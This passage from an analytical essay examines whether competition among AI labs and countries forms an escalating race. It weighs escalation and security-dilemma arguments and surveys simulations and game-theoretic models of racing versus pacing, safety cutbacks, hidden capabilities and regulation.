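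If they are right, the escalation diagram lacks an arrow from each lab's capability to its rival's. Say lab A gains 10 points on some test and leakage lets lab B gain 6. A's lead grows by only 4. A might decide that such a small lead isn't worth the cost and let others pay for the next discovery, which would slow the race, or it might work harder to stay ahead, which would speed it up.

The argument is weakest if AI systems take over the work of improving themselves. Arbel and Tokson doubt that this would produce exponential growth, but admit that a durable lead is possible if growth is exponential. For example, if two labs' capabilities both doubled every six months, a lab six months behind would always have half the leader's capability.

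Their most interesting claim is that talk of a race may create one. One country invests because it believes it is in a race, the other sees a threat and invests too, and the first takes this as proof that it was right. This reinforcing loop closely resembles the escalation archetype, with belief added as a variable. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, similarly argues that a country could start a war because it fears a rival is about to gain a decisive weapon, even if the weapon is a fantasy.

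Arbel and Tokson show that race language is common in Washington. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Arbel and Tokson don't measure how much of either country's investment results from this language. They think the language gives labs an excuse to neglect safety, and that without it labs would still compete but strike a more careful balance. That may be too hopeful, since commercial competition would continue whatever politicians called it.

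In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asks whether going fast benefits even the racer. Grace imagines chess champions playing aggressively at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but the event isn't a chess tournament, so their strategy is a mistake. Similarly, AI developers can race even though racing brings them no reward. Grace compares them to cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers.

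The distinction matters because people use the race to justify imposing large risks on others and to dismiss coordination as hopeless. Both arguments work only if the incentives favor speed, and the fact that everyone is hurrying doesn't establish that. The escalation archetype doesn't establish it either, because it doesn't specify whether rivals gain by speeding up.

Grace's comparison is limited because a city that leaves its horse outside is safe from the soldiers in that horse, but a lab that holds back may still suffer if a rival releases a dangerous model. Whether it is worthwhile for a lab to slow down on its own therefore depends on how much of the danger comes from its own system. Researchers use formal race models to try to work this out.

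### Feedback without the label

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre rejects the label "arms race" but keeps the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to be safer make others less safe. The political scientist Charles Glaser pointed out that making a rival less secure isn't bad in itself, since it can also deter the rival from attacking. But when the rival responds, both states can end up worse off.

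Scharre's main example is speed. One military automates some decisions so that it can react faster, and its rival automates more to keep up. Each step may be sensible, but eventually the fighting could move too fast for people to control. Scharre is willing to call this an "arms race in speed", in the looser sense that biologists use for predators and prey. In the escalation diagram, reaction speed would replace capability, and the arrows would stay the same.

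Scharre also warns of a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which militaries cut testing to field AI before their competitors. The most detailed example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. But the program manager blamed the skipped tests on a funding deadline, not a foreign rival. The case shows that an organization under pressure may skip tests, which is closer to the drifting goals archetype than to escalation, but it is weak evidence that competition between countries produces the pressure.

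Dropping the arms race label therefore does little to weaken the case for the escalation archetype. Wallace's test is for unusually fast growth in spending, while escalation requires only that each side responds to the other. Rivals can react to each other and still settle at a stable level, as the two-lab model showed when c was 0.5. But without the label, evidence from battleships and nuclear missiles no longer supports applying the archetype to AI, so any claim that AI rivals are escalating has to be based on how those rivals behave.

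### From states to companies

Wallace's threshold can't be applied directly to labs. It comes from the history of military budgets, and a young technology company may grow by more than 10 percent in an ordinary year. A version for companies would need a different baseline, such as the growth of similar firms that have no close rival.

The condition about causes applies better to AI labs. For a lab, the equivalent of a domestic cause is customer demand or cheaper chips, which were part of the outside push, g, in the two-lab model. Finding that labs' spending followed demand and did not respond to rivals' releases would be evidence against both an arms race and escalation.

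The security dilemma fits companies less well than states. States have no higher authority that can make them all stop. Scharre contrasts them with financial traders, whose regulators can halt the market automatically when prices move too fast. American labs are more like the traders, because one government could bind them all. It couldn't bind their Chinese competitors, so the dilemma between countries would remain. The stakes also differ, since a company that falls behind usually loses customers, not its physical safety. Anthropic's worry that the least careful developers would set the pace is closer to a security fear, but it concerns harm to everyone.

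The race to the bottom applies most easily to companies. Scharre suggests that competition may have contributed to accidents with self-driving cars and airline autopilots as companies hurried to market. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage argues that rivalry over AI pushes both companies and countries to cut corners on safety, and that this is already visible in the commercial sector. But companies may tolerate accidents less than armies do. Accidents caused nearly 32 percent of deaths among US service members from 2006 to 2020, which Scharre describes as "business as usual" for the military. A company with a comparable record would face lawsuits and lose customers, though these restrain it only if people can trace the harm to its product.

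## Do simulations and game-theoretic models do better?

Forrester's remedy for an untested loop diagram was to simulate it, and one group has tried this for AI policy. *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* (June 2026), by forum users WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues, describes a simulation of how progress in AI might lead to regulation that slows or stops it. The group built the simulation at AI Safety Camp, a program for people who want to try AI safety research.

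### A simulation of pausing AI

The model's main quantities include AI capability, people's capacity to control AI, public grievance and regulation, all on a scale from 0 to 1. A capability of 1 means artificial general intelligence, and many of the model's assumptions no longer hold at that level.

In the main reinforcing loop, more capable AI attracts investment and provides better research tools, which make AI more capable still. In a political balancing loop, growing capability makes AI more harmful and harder to control, the public grows angrier, and governments pass rules that limit capability. Activists speed up the passage of these rules and vested interests obstruct it. Growing capability also makes the economy depend on AI, which funds lobbying against a pause.

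WillPetillo and colleagues also built a smaller model with two quantities, a capacity that feeds on itself and a limiter that responds to it. One pair of equations that behaves as they describe is:

dC/dt = a(C − L)

dL/dt = b(C − L)

C is the capacity and L is the limiter. Each grows in proportion to the gap between them, C at rate a and L at rate b. Suppose C starts at 1, L starts at 0, and a is 0.5. If b is 0.25, capacity reaches 23 after ten periods and keeps growing exponentially. If b is 0.5, it reaches 6 and keeps growing linearly. If b is 1, it levels off at 2. Whether growth stops depends only on whether b is larger than a, and the other numbers affect only the timing and scale.

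So regulation has to respond quickly compared with the growth it is meant to limit. WillPetillo and colleagues therefore think modest transparency laws could matter more than they seem to, if they shorten the time between an incident and the government's response.

The parameters are the model's weak point. The team searched the research literature for evidence for and against each causal story, but the model reflects their own beliefs, and they treated an implausible result as a reason to reconsider the logic behind it. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but it makes a plausible result poor evidence for the model, since the team was steering toward plausible results. They call the result of such modeling "somewhat arbitrary", use the output mainly as a consistency check, and have not yet varied the parameters systematically. In this they are closer to Coyle, who valued diagrams for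 their own sake, than to Forrester.

The core loops also treat AI capability as a single quantity, with no rival labs, so the model can't show whether one lab's slowdown would affect another. RAND, a policy research organization, has simulated competition between two economies rather than labs. In the simulation, the leader's better technology spreads more widely, wider use improves the technology, and the profits pay for more hardware.

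### Adding choices and payoffs

The two-lab model of escalation assumed a number, c, for how strongly each lab reacts to the other. Game theory can explain why a lab would react that way. A game-theoretic model specifies the players, their choices, and each player's payoff for every combination of choices. The modeler then looks for an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own strategy.

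Suppose two labs each earn 3 if both pace and 2 if both race. Both prefer pacing, but what they do depends on the payoffs when they choose differently:

| Racing while the rival paces | Pacing while the rival races | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | Both race |
| 2.5 | 1 | Both race, or both pace |
| 2.5 | 2.2 | Both pace |

In the top row, a lab that leaves a pacing agreement gains 1, so the agreement fails. In the middle row, a lab that leaves loses 0.5, but a lab that is the only one to stop racing also loses, so either the agreement or the race can persist.

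*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model of an AI race. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster. If the teams know each other's capabilities and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster, the winner's safety level equals its lead, so a lead of 0.3 brings a 70 percent risk. If they consider losing to a rival only half as bad as a disaster, the same lead results in a safety level of 0.6 and a 40 percent risk. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses this effect to argue for a pledge to donate part of any enormous profits, which makes losing less bad.

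Armstrong and colleagues also mention a "ratchet effect", in which each team lowers its safety a little in response to the others. From outside this would look like drifting goals, though rivals cause every reduction. The equations give only the equilibrium, not the steps leading to it.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses an evolutionary model in which teams tend to copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating their best strategy. A team that skips safety works faster but may lose everything in a disaster. Suppose skipping safety makes a team 1.5 times as fast, and a large prize is close. If every team skips safety, they win prizes 1.5 times as fast but keep them only when no disaster occurs, which is worthwhile if the risk of disaster is below about 33 percent.

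Unsafe teams can spread at much higher risks because they win the whole prize against safe rivals and half against unsafe ones, while safe teams win half against each other and nothing against unsafe rivals. This triples the advantage of skipping safety, so the practice spreads until the risk reaches about 78 percent. Private and common interests conflict when the risk is between 33 and 78 percent. Outside that range they agree, and Han and colleagues argue that regulating safety there is either unnecessary or harmful. Adding teams that copy their rival's last move, which is close to the behavior in the escalation archetype, doesn't change these boundaries.

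### When pacing is worth more than racing

Fudenberg and Koh model the 2026 debate about pacing as a game between two firms. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. Capability is therefore a stock and speed is a flow, the distinction that Forrester found missing from causal loop diagrams.

A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions' readiness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk generally rises with the distance above the threshold, and it continues during a pause until the threshold catches up. Pacing means advancing along the threshold at speed g.

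A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β, where α is larger. If both firms race, their profits grow at rate α − β. If both pace, profits grow at g(α − β). Racing together therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to growth, at the price of a possible disaster. Fudenberg and Koh express that risk as an effective hazard, λ_eff, the constant disaster rate that would make racing worth as much as it is under the actual, changing risk. Joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing when:

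λ_eff ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5. Racing adds 0.5 to growth but carries an effective hazard of 0.9, so pacing is worth more. With a discount rate of 3, each unit of initial profit is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40 under pacing and 1/(3 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.34 under racing.

This compares two joint outcomes, but each firm controls only its own choice, so equilibrium depends on what a firm gains by acting alone. A firm that abandons pacing and races can always secure at least the joint racing payoff, because it sets the frontier and so faces the same risk as if both raced. Pacing therefore can't last if joint racing is worth more than joint pacing. If joint pacing is worth at least as much, it can last, because the other firm would race to catch up with a defector. The cutoff for pacing to be an equilibrium is therefore also 0.5.

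The cutoff for racing is higher. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses (1 − g)α of its own growth and gets no relief from its rival's progress. Racing therefore stops being an equilibrium only when λ_eff exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 1 in this example.

| Effective hazard | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.42 | Racing only |
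| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.34 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.31 | Pacing only |

In the 0.9 case, both firms would be better off pacing but may still race. Fudenberg and Koh consider a leader with a small lead, positioned exactly on the threshold. If its rival will pace after catching up, the leader does best to slow down and let it catch up. If the rival will race regardless, slowing down until it catches up is worth 0.3396 to the leader, while racing at once is worth 0.3448, or 1.5 percent more, so the race continues.

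The leader's behavior also depends on the starting point. If capability is already far above the threshold, the leader keeps racing even under the pacing strategy, because waiting for safety would sacrifice too much growth and expose the leader to risk. Firms that would have paced early on may not do so later.

Faster safety progress, higher risk and greater patience all favor pacing. But Fudenberg and Koh find that when risk rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, the racing equilibrium remains even if safety progresses almost as fast as racing.

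### The effect of hidden capabilities

In the model so far, each firm can see what the other has built. But labs use AI systems internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between developing a capability and deploying it. During the lag, a firm can race while its rival believes both are pacing. In the intermediate range of risk, firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough.

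For the same α, β, g and discount rate, with a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, the limit is about 0.61 units of time. At that lag, a cheating firm's profits are about 84 percent above their pacing level when its rival's response reaches the market. With a longer lag, cheating is more profitable than pacing, even though it starts a race. This supports giving outside evaluators access to unreleased models, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised. Access can't guarantee pacing, though, because racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

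Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about information. With two bitter rivals and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formulas give a 50 percent risk of disaster when nobody knows any team's capability, and 67 percent when everyone knows them all. The results differ because their teams choose a safety level only once, so they can learn that a rival is close but can't respond to cheating. Real labs respond to each other repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is the better guide to evaluators' access.

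### Eighteen months or 69

Gan models the timing of a race among three labs during a "takeoff" period, which begins with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any lab destroys the stakes of all three.

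In one model, racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, they finish in 69 months with a 6 percent chance.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are assumptions rather than findings. Gan set the share of computing power that racing labs devote to research at 50 percent, then adjusted how much the prize rewards early arrival until the labs chose that share. Gan also assumed that computing power doubles every six months, that the prize makes up half the industry's final value, and that 5 percent of computing power goes to safety. Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, "not estimates".

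The 69-month figure is a result of the model, but it depends on those inputs. The common rule cuts the research share from 50 percent to 0.06 percent, which is close to a pause. Labs still finish because their computing power grows about 2,900-fold in 69 months. If chip supplies grew more slowly, labs would take longer to finish with the same share.

The model also shows why the labs race. Under the common rule, they accept another month of delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.0025. A racing lab requires a reduction of 0.083, 33 times as much. Impatience accounts for 0.0025 of that. Another 0.005 arises because each lab counts only a third of the hazard it adds, and the remaining 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize.

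When Gan starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent. Below about 12 percent, labs don't choose the 50 percent share however large the reward for arriving early, so the model can't reproduce the race it is supposed to explain. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, but those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, which should make catastrophe more likely.

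Gan predicts that the White House Accord will not slow the race, because it leaves the reward for speed in place. The Accord's audits might still push labs to do more safety work. In the model, if every lab spent 25 percent of its computing power on safety, racing labs would spend the other 75 percent on research, leaving none for customers, and the risk would fall only from 75 to 54 percent. The lack of computing power for customers suggests that the model omits a lot, including the revenue labs would earn from them during takeoff.

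Restraint by one lab achieves little more. If one lab alone adopts the 0.06 percent share, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. The rivals respond in the direction that the escalation diagram predicts, but this depends on the payoffs. Starting from equal speeds, a small slowdown by one lab makes the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps regardless of who wins. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up.

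Gan's model is also relevant to the argument that leaked knowledge makes leads too short to be worth pursuing. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real leaks are partial and late, so they would have a weaker effect.

### What each method leaves out

Simulations and game-theoretic models can both locate thresholds, which a plain diagram can't. The strength of each reaction is an input to the simulations, but the games derive it from incentives, which makes games more useful for judging a policy that changes those incentives, such as a shared prize or a binding speed limit.

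Simulations are better suited to representing delays than game-theoretic models are. WillPetillo and colleagues' simulation can trace a harm through public awareness, political pressure and legislation, with a delay at each step. Fudenberg and Koh's model includes one fixed lag, and the labs in Gan's model choose a research share only once, so they can't react to events during the takeoff.

The games have no real counterpart to drifting goals. Each lab is a single decision-maker with fixed aims, so a cut in safety is always a deliberate response to incentives. This leaves out staff getting used to a lower standard, or a manager skipping tests to meet a deadline that the company's leaders never considered. Gan holds the safety share fixed in the main model, and Fudenberg and Koh's firms can't affect the safety threshold. A simulation could include the standard as a stock that falls after each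 missed target. WillPetillo and colleagues include a similar loop for the whole industry, in which companies narrow "safety" to mean minor problems, but it doesn't describe what happens inside a lab.

None of these models of competition is based on measurements of the labs. Han and colleagues say they turned to theory because data on the AI race are hard to get. EleutherAI, a research group, handled uncertainty better in a feedback simulation of AI oversight. It based some parameters on evidence and drew the uncertain ones at random over many runs. It also listed predictions and found support for one of them.

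### Could the record count against the game models?

Like the drifting goals archetype, Fudenberg and Koh's model can fit both racing and slowing down, since both are equilibria when risk is intermediate. The model doesn't explain what would move labs from one equilibrium to the other. It also appeared after the calls for a slowdown in 2026, so it didn't predict them.

Outside that range, the model does rule out some behavior, since two firms that start tied at the safety threshold can't keep pacing forever if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff. To test this, researchers would need values for α, β, g and the hazard. They might estimate α and β from how a lab's revenue changes after its own releases and its rivals'. The hazard is much harder to estimate because nobody has observed the kind of disaster in question. Labs also act on the risk they perceive, which may differ from the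 actual risk, so a researcher could explain almost any behavior by adjusting the assumed belief.

The model's predictions about direction are easier to test. If outside evaluators reduce how long labs can hide their progress, pacing should become easier to sustain. If labs that admit evaluators slowed down and similar labs that refuse them did not, that would be modest evidence for the model.

Gan's forecast about the Accord has the advantage of concerning future events. Researchers could check it if labs disclosed how they divide computing power between research, safety and customers. A large drop in the research share during 2027, with no binding limit on speed and no shortage of chips or money, would count against the model. But a share that stayed high would hardly distinguish Gan's explanation from the escalation archetype, or from the simpler view that voluntary agreements without penalties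 rarely change much.
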